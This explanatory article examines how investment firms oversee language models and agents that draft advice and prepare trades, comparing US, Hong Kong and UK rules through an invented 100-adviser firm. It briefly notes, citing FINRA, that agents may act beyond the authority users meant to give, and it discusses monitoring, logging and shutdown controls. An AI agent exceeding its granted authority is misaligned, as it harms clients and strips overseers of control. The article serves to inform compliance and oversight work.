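# Human oversight of AI-assisted investment advice, and matching models and review to the stakes

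## What AI-assisted investment advice is and who answers for it

AI-assisted investment advice is advice about a client's money in which a computer model does part of the work, such as summarising the meeting, looking up product rules, drafting the recommendation or preparing the trades. A licensed firm, usually through a named adviser, still gives the advice. Firms have long used software in this business. "Robo-advisers", for instance, put a client into a ready-made portfolio based on a questionnaire. Language models are newer. They are AI systems that produce text, and a firm can connect them to its client records, research and trading systems. Human oversight is the work people do to catch a model's errors before, or soon after, they reach a client.

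A firm that uses these models has to decide which outputs a person must read closely and where the most accurate model is worth its price. Both decisions depend on how much harm a wrong output can do, which depends on what advice is and how models make mistakes.

### Recommendations, suitability and fiduciary duty

A recommendation is a suggestion to a particular client to buy, sell, hold or transfer an investment, or to adopt a strategy, such as drawing a fixed share of a pension each year. General information, such as "bond prices usually fall when interest rates rise", does not address a particular client's situation. "You should move your bond fund into cash" is a recommendation, and so is "leave it where it is". The distinction can be unclear. A list of five funds is information in a newspaper, but it is close to a recommendation when an adviser sends it to one client the day after a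 meeting about that client's savings. Each country has its own legal test for what counts as a recommendation.

Language models make it easy to cross the line from information to advice without anyone noticing. An adviser who asks a research tool how pension withdrawals are taxed gets information. If the adviser adds the client's age, savings and plans to the question, the tool may well return a suggestion about what that client should do.

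Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's circumstances, aims and tolerance for loss. The adviser therefore has to find out the client's income, debts and dependants, when they will need the money, and how much they could lose without changing how they live. For example, a 58-year-old whose former employer has promised a pension for life might reasonably swap it for an invested pot if they have large savings elsewhere and poor health. The same swap could be ruinous for someone with nothing else, even if every figure in the report recommending it is right. Suitability depends on what the adviser knew, or should have found out, at the time, not on how the investment later performs.

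A fiduciary duty is stricter than a suitability test. It is a duty of care and loyalty that requires the adviser to put the client's interests ahead of their own and to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. If two funds suit a client equally well and one pays the firm a higher commission, either fund would pass a suitability test, but a fiduciary can't choose between them based on the commission. Whether an adviser owes this duty depends on the country and the type of licence.

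A person who reviews a model's draft has to compare its statements with the sources and its recommendation with the client's situation. The second comparison may need facts the model never had, such as a divorce that the client mentioned on the phone and nobody wrote down. Loyalty is even harder to check from a single draft. If a firm stocks its research library mostly with its own funds, the model will tend to suggest those funds, and each suggestion may look fine by itself.

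### How a language model produces an answer, and a wrong one

A language model continues the text it is given, which here consists of the firm's instructions, the adviser's question and any documents the firm's software has attached. It computes a probability for each fragment of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers adjust until the model predicts a vast body of writing well. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

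That procedure does not guarantee that a sentence is true. If the attached factsheet gives a fund's annual charge, the most likely continuation is usually the right number. If the factsheet is missing, or lists different charges for two share classes, the most likely continuation of "the annual charge is" is still a number, and the model may supply a wrong one that looks right. False output that a model presents as fact is called hallucination. *GenAI*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, defines hallucination to include both inaccurate and misleading output.

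Reliable source documents reduce hallucination, as does training a model to indicate when it lacks an answer, but neither eliminates it. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) gives the example of a model that misreads a policy term. This error can happen even when the correct document is attached.

The same question can also get two different answers. Most systems pick each fragment of text partly at random, weighted by its probability, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer. Reducing the randomness helps, but a small change of wording, a longer conversation beforehand or a new version of the model can still change the result. Mills regards this as tolerable in drafting and analysis, but much harder to defend where a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently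 from another. For example, two clients with nearly identical pensions might get opposite drafts, one favouring a transfer and the other advising against it. Both drafts might read persuasively, and the firm would have no good explanation for the difference.

### What an agent adds

An agent is a model that plans steps and acts through tools, for example by preparing or placing an order. The surrounding software lets the model call other programs, such as one that reads the portfolio, one that fetches prices, and one that sends a list of trades to the order system. The software adds the result of each call to the text the model is working from, and the model continues until it has finished the task.

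When an agent places a wrong order, it changes what the client owns, whereas an error in a summary is harmless until someone relies on it. Errors can also compound. An agent that misreads the target mix of shares and bonds at the second step will carry the mistake into every later trade. FINRA adds that agents may act beyond the authority the user meant to give, and that long chains of steps are hard to trace afterwards.

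Mills notes that some products sold as "agents" are older rule-based workflows with little autonomy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little evidence of fully autonomous trading with generative AI (models that create text and other content). The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes firms exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution.

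### Five roles for the person

The term "human in the loop" means that a person reviews an output before anyone uses it or it reaches the client. It doesn't specify how much the person does. Mills describes five roles the person could play, taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington. Scales of this kind are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same five levels, traces the idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

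In an advice firm the roles might look like this:

- As operator, the adviser runs the work and calls on the model for help. Before a client meeting, the adviser asks it to summarise the terms of an annuity.
- As collaborator, the adviser plans and works alongside the model and can take over any part. They build a retirement plan together: the model runs the projections and the adviser rewrites the assumptions about spending.
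- As consultant, the adviser gives guidance while the model leads. The model works out how to move a client from six old funds into two, and asks whether the client would prefer to spread the tax bill over two years.
- As approver, the adviser signs off the key steps. An agent prepares the trades that would bring a portfolio back to its agreed mix, then waits for a yes or no.
- As observer, the adviser monitors results. An agent rebalances the portfolio whenever shares drift more than five percentage points from target, and the adviser reads the log and can switch the agent off.

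The term "consultant" causes some confusion because it can refer to the human or the AI. Feng and colleagues use it for the human, whom the agent consults and who may have no means of editing the work directly. The executive summary of the Mills Review at one point seems to use it for the AI, which recommends options while the human decides. An adviser who makes the decision has a bigger job than one who only supplies preferences, so a firm that borrows the term should specify which meaning it intends.

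Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would work at each of five levels of autonomy. Even a very capable agent may still be required to stop before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends heavily on the tools available. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy and low agency.

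An investment firm can limit an AI agent in two separate ways, by requiring it to stop for review more often or by taking away some of its tools. An agent with no connection to the order system can't place a bad trade, even if people rarely check its work.

Feng and colleagues think the operator arrangement suits high-stakes expert work, where errors have serious consequences and someone has to be accountable. They think the approver arrangement suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, but they worry that a disengaged approver will approve decisions without properly checking them. They support these judgements with reasoning and illustrative sketches. The essay reports no experiment, so a firm can use it to describe its arrangement but not to estimate how many errors an approver would catch.

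Mills uses the roles to show how the risks change. With an operator, the main concerns are accuracy and how far to rely on the output. Collaborators and consultants may rely on the model too much or challenge it too little. When the person only approves, much depends on how well the firm set the permissions beforehand. With an observer, consent, accountability and redress become the difficult questions, because nobody made the individual decision. Mills doesn't expect every use to move all the way from operator to observer, and thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous.

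### The firm answers for the output

Regulators agree that the firm answers for the output, whatever role the person has and whoever built the model. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as to any other tool. Mills concludes that firms will remain responsible for their services when they use third-party models or agents, and reports that no firm argued for changing the UK regime that holds senior managers personally accountable. In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes the regulator's message as a reminder that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The FSB sets no binding rules, and notes that adopting its suggested practices would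 not release a firm from local law.

The principle matters most when a firm buys its models from an outside supplier, as many do, because the firm must then answer for models it may not be able to fully inspect. In a 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 UK financial firms, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they classed as highly material (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). About a third of respondents said that limited transparency into external systems constrained their use.

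People who get investment advice from a regulated firm have someone to hold responsible for it, but people who ask a general-purpose chatbot usually don't. In research for the Mills Review, around 26% of consumers said they trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

### How far firms have gone, and an invented example

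DIGIT reports that 86% of firms in the same survey were using AI. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% used agents for sensitive actions such as executing trades or planned to in the coming year. The respondents included banks and insurers, so the figures describe finance in general.

Estimates of how many advisers use AI vary a lot. *Advisor AI use hits 80%, but client time still falls short* (Almazora, 2026) reports on a survey by the research company Morningstar. The software vendor Dynamic Planner put the share of advice professionals using AI at 41%, according to Professional Adviser's *Advice professionals using AI up 46% since 2025* (2026). The two surveys covered different groups, and neither number deserves much weight alone. How advisers use AI is less in doubt. *Advisors want more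 client time. Is AI actually giving it to them?* (Williams, 2026) reports from a Vanguard and Escalent survey that advisers use it mostly for administrative tasks such as meeting notes. FINRA lists summarising and extracting information as the top use among its members.

The example in this section is an invented firm with 100 advisers and 20,000 clients. It uses language models for five jobs. The errors and all the numbers in the table are also invented.

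| Use | Outputs per week | Per adviser | What an error might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | 2,000 | 20 | Omits the client's plan to stop work next year |
| B. Answers to advisers' questions, from a research library | 5,000 | 50 | Quotes last year's tax allowance |
| C. Client letters containing figures | 1,000 | 10 | Swaps the values of two accounts |
| D. Drafted recommendations on pension transfers and withdrawals | 200 | 2 | Proposes giving up a guaranteed income that the client needs |
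| E. Portfolio rebalancings prepared by an agent | 500 | 5 | Sells the wrong holding |

That comes to 8,700 outputs a week. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, the work would take 725 hours a week, or more than seven hours for every adviser. Five minutes is longer than many of the library answers need and far too short for a pension transfer. The drafted recommendations make up only about 2% of the volume, but a single bad one could leave a client without a secure retirement.

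Advisers are operators in uses A and B, and collaborators in C if they work on the letters rather than just send them. Use D is harder to classify because the role depends on what the adviser does, whatever the firm's policy calls it. An adviser who checks the draft against the client's file and rewrites it is a collaborator, while one who only reads and signs it is an approver. In E, the adviser approves trades that the agent has prepared. The firm could make that adviser an observer by dropping the sign-off, without changing the model.

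Errors in one of the five uses can also carry into another. If the model that drafts recommendations works from the meeting summaries, a sentence missing from a summary in A can lead to an unsuitable recommendation in D. A reviewer who compares the draft only with the summary will miss the error because the two agree.

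## Establishing what United States rules require

The duty to review a language model's output comes from general rules on recommendations, supervision and messages to clients, which apply regardless of how a firm produced the text. Neither FINRA nor the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, has a rule that requires a person to review an output because a language model wrote it.

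The rules that apply depend on the registration the firm is acting under. A broker-dealer, or broker for short, carries out and recommends trades, often for a commission, and answers to the SEC and FINRA. An investment adviser usually charges a continuing fee and owes clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Many firms hold both registrations, and this section assumes the invented firm does too.

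### What a broker must know before recommending anything

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, governs brokers' recommendations to people investing for personal or household purposes. The eCFR, the federal government's online code, has the full text under *Regulation best interest*. A broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation by meeting four obligations, which cover disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance.

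The care obligation matters most for reviewing a model's work. Using reasonable diligence, care and skill, the broker must:

- understand the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs, and reasonably believe that it could be in some retail customers' best interest;
- have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the best interest of this customer, given their circumstances, and doesn't put the broker's interest first;
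- have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades isn't excessive when taken together, even if each trade looks fine alone.

FINRA confirms, in a footnote to its advertising FAQ, that the regulation applies when a broker uses AI to make a recommendation to a retail customer. The obligation binds both the firm and the individual who makes the recommendation. Automated advisers operate without a person approving each piece of advice, so their "reasonable basis" can presumably rest on a tested process. But an adviser who issues a model's draft under their own name needs their own basis for the advice.

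According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, an adviser can't rely solely on the firm's list of approved investments for that basis, and remains responsible for personally understanding an investment before recommending it. The bulletin has no legal force, but it shows how the agency's staff read the rules. The staff were writing about human colleagues, not language models, but it's hard to see why a model's draft should count for more than the work of the firm's own research team.

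The staff also think an adviser should compare reasonably available alternatives early on, not after making the choice. AI drafting makes this awkward because a draft usually already contains a choice. An adviser who accepts the draft and then asks the model to list alternatives for the file is doing what the staff warn against. Comparing share classes of a single fund probably isn't enough either. If the firm offers few investments, the best of them may still be wrong for the client, in which case the adviser shouldn't recommend any of them.

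The staff also say that an adviser who lacks sufficient information about a client should generally hold off on making a recommendation until they have it. A language model will often write a confident draft without that information.

### Who checks the adviser

FINRA's Rule 3110, *Supervision*, requires each broker to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. As amended to November 2020, the rule requires the broker's procedures to provide for a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to review all transactions in its securities business and document the review in writing.

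A supplementary paragraph lets the firm use a risk-based system, although the rule read alone seems to require a sign-off on every trade. The principal doesn't have to review each transaction in detail if the system provides enough information to focus on the areas with the greatest numbers and risks of violation. The rule therefore already allows a firm to review pension transfers more closely than routine rebalancing.

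The adviser's own check doesn't count as the principal's review. Rule 3110 requires procedures that stop supervisors from supervising their own activities, with an exception for firms where that isn't possible, such as a one-person business. An adviser who corrects and signs a model's draft has done part of their own job under Regulation Best Interest, but the principal still has to do theirs. People who call for "human sign-off" on AI output often don't specify whether they mean the adviser's check or the principal's review.

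The rule is more specific about reviewing letters and internal messages. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on significant issues. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." That sentence doesn't cover trades or recommendations themselves, but it is the closest Rule 3110 comes to addressing reviewers who click "approve" without reading.

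FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applies all this to language models. Firms should evaluate a generative AI tool before deploying it, and the rules also cover AI features embedded in products they already have. These features are easy to miss because a software update can add a "summarise" button to the client database without anyone at the firm deciding to adopt AI.

The notice also covers firms that use AI in their supervision, for example to screen emails. Their procedures "should address" the model's reliability and accuracy, data privacy and integrity, and model risk management, on which US bank regulators have separate guidance. FINRA states that the notice creates no new requirements.

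### Letters, chatbots and mass mailings

FINRA's Rule 2210 sorts a broker's written messages into correspondence, retail communications and institutional communications, according to FINRA's *Communications with the Public*. A message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, and one to more than 25 is a retail communication. A principal must generally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it, as the trade publication A-Team Insight explains. A firm may send correspondence without prior review if it trains its staff in the procedures, documents the training and checks that they follow it.

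Most of the 1,000 letters a week in use C go to one client each, so they are correspondence. If an adviser has the model write a paragraph promoting a new bond fund and sends it to 300 clients, the paragraph is a retail communication and a principal has to approve it before it is sent. General market commentary that promotes nothing is exempt from prior approval. FINRA says chatbot messages may fall into any of the three categories, depending on who receives them and how many recipients there are.

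Content standards are the same in every case. A FINRA official quoted in Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers* said that material made with a chatbot must be fair and balanced and not misleading. The official was less sure how FINRA's 2008 guidance on ghostwritten material applies to AI.

### What an investment adviser owes

An investment adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole advisory relationship, whereas Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation. SEC staff believe the two standards generally lead to substantially similar responsibilities to retail investors. The main practical difference for AI is monitoring. An adviser with a continuing duty has to keep the client's profile up to date, and a model working from a two-year-old profile may produce poor advice even if it makes no errors.

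The SEC has penalised advisers for failing to consider alternatives. In settled cases in 2021 and 2022, it found that Rothschild Investment Corp. and O.N. Investment Management had chosen money market funds that generated revenue-sharing payments for the adviser or an affiliate, without considering available cheaper funds. Neither case involved a language model, but a model that tends to recommend the firm's own funds could easily repeat the mistake for thousands of clients.

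The compliance rule under the Advisers Act, Rule 206(4)-7, requires a registered adviser to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The rule doesn't require the adviser to check each output, but a firm that lets a model draft advice without a written procedure for checking it would struggle to defend its policies as reasonably designed.

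Many firms may be in that position. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI. Firms do seem worried, though. In an industry survey covered in *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026), 85% called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points in a year.

### What FINRA's 2026 report asks for

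FINRA gave generative AI its own section for the first time in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025. The wording is mild. Firms considering these tools "may want to consider" a list of points:

- formal review and approval of proposed uses, involving both business and technology experts;
- clear policies for developing, using and monitoring the tools, with comprehensive documentation;
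- testing for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy;
- ongoing monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs.

FINRA says monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and human-in-the-loop review with regular checks for errors or bias. For agents, FINRA says firms may consider how to monitor their access to systems, how to track and restrict their actions, and "where to have" a human in the loop, which leaves the firm to decide where a person should step in.

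FINRA (2025) writes in the opening pages that the report creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones, and that readers shouldn't infer that it requires any practice beyond existing rules.

Law firms nonetheless read the same section differently. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* tells firms to require human sign-off on recommendations that AI generates or summarises, "aligning with the 2026 Report's human-in-the-loop expectations". Goodwin turns FINRA's points into a list of what compliant programmes "should include". DLA Piper (2025) says FINRA expects firms to modify their supervisory procedures "to the extent necessary", which is closer to the existing rules. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) mostly keeps to FINRA's wording, describing what FINRA "encourages" firms to consider. But it also says that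 firms using AI for supervision "should ensure" that their policies address the model's reliability, where FINRA's report uses only "may consider". The 2024 notice was firmer on this point than the later report.

The text supports the milder reading. The AI section doesn't require sign-off on every recommendation, and it gives human review as one example of what monitoring might include. Baker Donelson makes a different argument, that firms should treat the report as a preview of examiners' questions. This prediction about examiners could well be right even though the list isn't binding.

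Shumaker's sign-off may also be a good policy for a firm like the invented one. But the legal case for it comes from Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty, which require someone giving personal advice to have a reasonable basis for that advice.

Reading too much into the report can lead a firm to promise more review than it can do. Rule 3110 requires a firm to enforce its written procedures as well as write them. If the invented firm's procedures promised human review of every AI output, it would have to do 8,700 reviews a week, including 5,000 of library answers that advisers mostly use for background. It would probably break its own procedures within days, and an examiner could hold that against it.

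FINRA has since become more concrete about agents. In January 2026 it asked firms how they were approaching them, according to *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (InvestmentNews, 2026). It published its next annual report on December 7, 2026. A quarter of member firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

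Those are still suggestions, but the one on trading is directly relevant to use E, where an agent prepares 500 portfolio rebalancings a week. An agent that lists trades for an adviser to enter stays within the suggestion, but one connected to the order system that waits for the adviser's approval probably doesn't, even though the adviser approves the same trades in both cases.

### A withdrawn rule and the cases over false claims

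In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics that covered tools that predict or guide investors' behaviour. Brokers and advisers would have had to identify any conflict of interest in such a tool that put the firm ahead of the investor, and then eliminate or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict wouldn't have been enough. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others, and would have to issue a new proposal to revive it.

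The withdrawal leaves the general duties in place, though they fit models a little awkwardly. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to mitigate incentives that might lead an individual employee to put their own interest first, but a model earns no commission. If a firm tunes its model to favour profitable funds, the conflict is the firm's. The firm generally has to disclose or eliminate that conflict, and the recommendation must still meet the care obligation.

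Enforcement has concentrated on firms that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice often called "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC settled with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 in penalties. It found that Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in AI-driven investment decisions when it had no such capability, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. That October the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and two individuals over claims about AI-powered trading. In April 2025 the SEC and the Justice Department charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that the founder told investors AI was completing purchases that workers made by hand.

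These cases are about false statements, so we can infer little from them about how the SEC would treat a firm that passed on a model's bad advice unchecked. But they are relevant to what a firm says about its human oversight. If the invented firm's website promised that "an expert reviews everything our AI produces", the claim would need to be true.

### Whether prompts and outputs are records

To explain a recommendation later, a firm needs to know what the model received and what it produced. The law is unsettled on whether brokers must keep this material. SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 list the records that brokers must make and keep, including business communications. Both rules predate generative AI, and as of July 2026 neither the SEC nor FINRA had stated whether a prompt or its output qualifies, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026).

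In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan find compelling arguments both for treating a prompt as a mere software command, like a database search, and for treating it like an electronic message or internal memo, particularly if an adviser describes a client's situation and asks what to do. They suggest that cautious brokers consider limiting business use of AI to approved platforms that save both prompts and outputs.

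The answer is clearer once the text goes to a client. A letter counts as a communication whether a person or a model drafted it, and Covington notes that chatbot outputs may need review and retention too. Rule 3110 also requires the firm's records to show who prepared and who reviewed each piece of outgoing correspondence. When a model writes the letter, it makes sense to record both the adviser who asked for it and the model that drafted it. Investment advisers have a separate rule, 204-2, which was also written without prompts in mind and requires them to keep written communications they send or receive about advice given or proposed.

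The uncertainty is a weak reason to throw prompts away. Storing text is cheap, and without the prompts a firm can't tell whether a model misread a document or never received it. But logs also preserve evidence of careless use and contain sensitive client information that the firm must protect.

### Explaining a pension transfer to an examiner

Each year the SEC publishes a list of what its examiners will focus on. The list for fiscal 2026 included the accuracy and oversight of AI and automated tools, according to Barnes & Thornburg. A staff disclaimer in the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) states that the list creates no new obligations. For fiscal 2027 the SEC replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the current administration's term, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. Examiners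 will look at whether an investment's costs, time horizon and ease of sale fit the client. At brokers they will check recommendations to move retirement savings into a new account, and look more closely at those made to older investors and retirement savers. These checks clearly cover Use D, the drafting of recommendations on pension transfers and withdrawals.

Suppose a 58-year-old client can take either a pension of $2,400 a month for life, starting next year, or a lump sum of $400,000 now. The model drafts a recommendation to take the lump sum and invest it in a retirement account, for which the firm would charge 1% a year. The draft assumes that the client will work until 65. The client had told the adviser they planned to stop next year, but the model's meeting summary left this out.

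To replace the pension, the client would have to withdraw $28,800 in the first year, or 7.2% of the lump sum, and pay the firm about $4,000 on top. Withdrawals at that rate could well exhaust the money within the client's lifetime. The transfer might have been defensible for someone who didn't need the income until 65.

An examiner who asks why the firm recommended the transfer would want answers to several questions:

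| Question | What the firm should be able to produce | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the adviser know about the client? | A current profile, including the plan to stop work, checked against the adviser's own notes | Yes. The adviser needs enough accurate information to have a reasonable basis |
| Why not keep the pension? | A comparison of income, costs, tax and risk, made before settling on the transfer | SEC staff consider the comparison a key part of the duty of care. They don't require a written version but warn that compliance may be hard to show without one |
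| What did the firm stand to gain? | Disclosure that it earns the 1% fee only if the client transfers | Yes |
| Who supervised the adviser? | The principal's review, or the risk-based procedure that explains why there was no detailed one | Yes under Rule 3110 if the firm acted as a broker. If it acted as an investment adviser, its own written policies apply |
| What did the model contribute? | The prompt, source documents, draft, model version and the adviser's changes | Unsettled for prompts and drafts. FINRA suggests considering logs and version tracking |

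Federal pension law may add conditions of its own.

An examiner can learn little from the adviser's signature alone. An adviser who checked the draft against their own notes would have found the missing retirement date, redone the comparison and probably advised the client to keep the pension. If the log shows that the adviser opened the draft, changed nothing and signed it 40 seconds later, the firm has complied with a sign-off policy but has also recorded that nobody had a reasonable basis for the advice.

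## Establishing what Hong Kong, United Kingdom and European Union rules require

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), unlike the SEC or FINRA, explicitly asks firms to have a person check what a language model writes. It issued its circular on generative AI language models on November 12, 2024, with immediate effect. UK and EU rules are closer to those in the United States. They hold the firm responsible for its advice and mostly leave it to work out where human review is needed. To compare the rules, suppose the invented firm also had offices in Hong Kong, London and Dublin, and used its models for the same five jobs in each.

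### Which uses Hong Kong counts as high-risk

The circular applies to licensed corporations, the firms that the SFC licenses to advise on securities, manage assets or trade. It applies whether a firm built its model, bought it or took it from an open platform, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*. Firms can match their controls to the risk of each use. However, the SFC generally treats giving "investment recommendations, investment advice or investment research to investors or clients" as high-risk, according to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024). Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) explains that this is because a bad output could misinform people or lead the firm to recommend unsuitable products.

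The drafted recommendations in use D clearly fall into this class. The library answers in B are a less clear case because they go to advisers, not clients. But an adviser can pass an answer to a client by pasting it into an email, and the software may not detect this. The SFC's list isn't exhaustive, and senior management has to identify other high-risk uses by considering how wrong output would affect clients. The firm should probably include the agent's rebalancings in E on that basis, since a wrong one sells something the client meant to keep.

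### Four extra measures for high-risk uses

For a high-risk use, the SFC expects four things on top of its general controls:

- The firm validates the model and keeps monitoring it, to bring its factual accuracy up to a level that suits the use.
- A person reviews the output for factual accuracy before passing it on to the user.
- The firm tests whether the output holds up when someone words the prompt differently.
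- If clients deal with the model directly, the firm tells them every time that they are dealing with AI and that the output may be inaccurate. A single notice when they open the account isn't enough.

"A level that suits the use" gives no figure, so a firm has to choose an acceptable error rate and justify it. It could tolerate a rate in background answers that would be indefensible in pension transfers.

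The human review is meant to catch hallucination, so the reviewer checks facts. A reviewer could confirm every figure in the 58-year-old client's draft and still pass advice to give up income the client couldn't do without. The duty to check whether advice suits the client comes from the SFC's general code of conduct, which requires a recommendation to be reasonable given what the firm knows, or should know, about the client. One adviser can do both checks, but if the procedure mentions only "factual accuracy", the adviser will tend to check only the facts.

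The test with varied prompts checks for the inconsistency that Mills worried about, where similar clients get different answers. The invented firm could take 40 old pension cases and give each to the model in five wordings, such as "Should this client transfer?" and "Draft a recommendation on keeping or moving this pension". If the recommendation changes with the wording, either the case is finely balanced or at least one draft is wrong, and the firm learns this without paying an expert to judge all 200 drafts. A model that gives the same bad advice five times will still pass, so the test can't replace the check on accuracy.

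Debevoise adds that firms should keep testing and monitoring a high-risk model even when a person reviews its output. This seems right, because a reviewer who catches most errors will still miss more of them if an update makes the model worse, and the firm might not notice from the reviews alone.

### Duties that come with building and launching a system

Many firms count as developers under the circular without having trained a model. Clifford Chance explains that the development requirements apply to a firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on the firm's own examples), connects it to documents or tools, or adds content filters. A firm that only sets the basic options in an off-the-shelf product does not have to meet those requirements, but it still has to manage the model once it is in use.

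The invented firm's research library finds documents and attaches them to the adviser's question, so the firm would be a developer. It should test the whole chain from question to answer, including whether the library attaches the right document. Where practicable, it should also separate the people who build the system from those who validate and approve it. A firm with 100 advisers may have only a few technical staff, so it might need someone from compliance or outside the firm to validate and approve the system.

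The circular also refers to an older duty, under Hong Kong's Information Rules, to notify the SFC of significant changes in the nature of a firm's business and the services it provides. Firms planning a high-risk use must comply with it. Launching a chatbot that recommends funds to clients almost certainly changes the service significantly, while letting advisers draft with a model may not. The SFC encourages firms to discuss high-risk plans with it early, preferably while they are still planning, and a firm that isn't sure whether it must notify has little to lose by asking.

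### How much flexibility Hong Kong allows

A&O Shearman points out that a blanket requirement for human review may be impractical for some activities, such as screening staff messages for misconduct, and says the SFC allows some flexibility case by case. This gives a firm little basis for skipping review of investment advice, because message screening produces nothing for clients and most of the messages are innocent. The invented firm would also struggle to argue that nobody has time to read its recommendations, since it drafts only two a week per adviser.

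Agents are harder to oversee because they take so many steps. A single rebalancing might involve thirty price lookups before the agent lists any trades. In November 2026 the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, said it was impractical for people to review every intermediate step, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026). Leung also worried about compounding errors, unauthorised actions and accidental disruption to other institutions.

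Leung suggested that firms first give agents more autonomy in lower-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes. Advice, portfolio decisions and trading need stricter safeguards. The SFC plans further principles-based guidance on agents, drawing partly on trials in a "sandbox" for testing generative AI. Hong Kong's banking, securities, insurance and pensions regulators expanded the sandbox in their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA, 2026).

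On the same day as Leung's speech, the SFC published a survey of 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong. Thirty percent already used agents in their business and another 25% were running pilots, according to 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026). The SFC said controls should match an application's powers and potential impact, and that it would not require human approval of every output or action. A few days earlier, its chairman, Kelvin Wong, had said firms must keep genuine and effective human oversight of major decisions about clients' interests and investments.

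The 2026 statements probably apply the 2024 review requirement to the finished recommendation and not to the steps the agent took to produce it, such as the thirty price lookups. On a quick reading they seem to drop the requirement, but neither news report mentions a change to the circular, so a Hong Kong firm should assume that someone still has to check advice before the client gets it.

### The UK's Consumer Duty and suitability rules

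The UK has no general rule requiring a person to review a model's output. Advice firms must satisfy the Consumer Duty, which concerns customer outcomes, the suitability rules, which concern each recommendation, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people answerable for parts of the business. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Mills Review leaves the Duty and the regime unchanged, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

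The Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. Avoiding foreseeable harm is the most awkward requirement for firms that use language models, because the industry now knows that a model can invent a plausible number. A firm that sent out unchecked figures could hardly argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. But the Duty requires only what is reasonable, so a firm that checks its letters properly and still misses a rare error hasn't necessarily breached it.

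Firms must also write to customers in a way they can understand, and monitor the results customers get. For the client letters in use C, that means checking both the account values and the impression the letter gives, because a letter can state a fund's value correctly and still leave the client believing it can't fall.

Monitoring can reveal problems that no single review would. Suppose the invented firm found that clients whose advice began as a model's draft moved their pensions twice as often as other clients with similar finances. Each draft might have looked reasonable to the adviser who signed it, but the firm would have to find out why the two groups differed.

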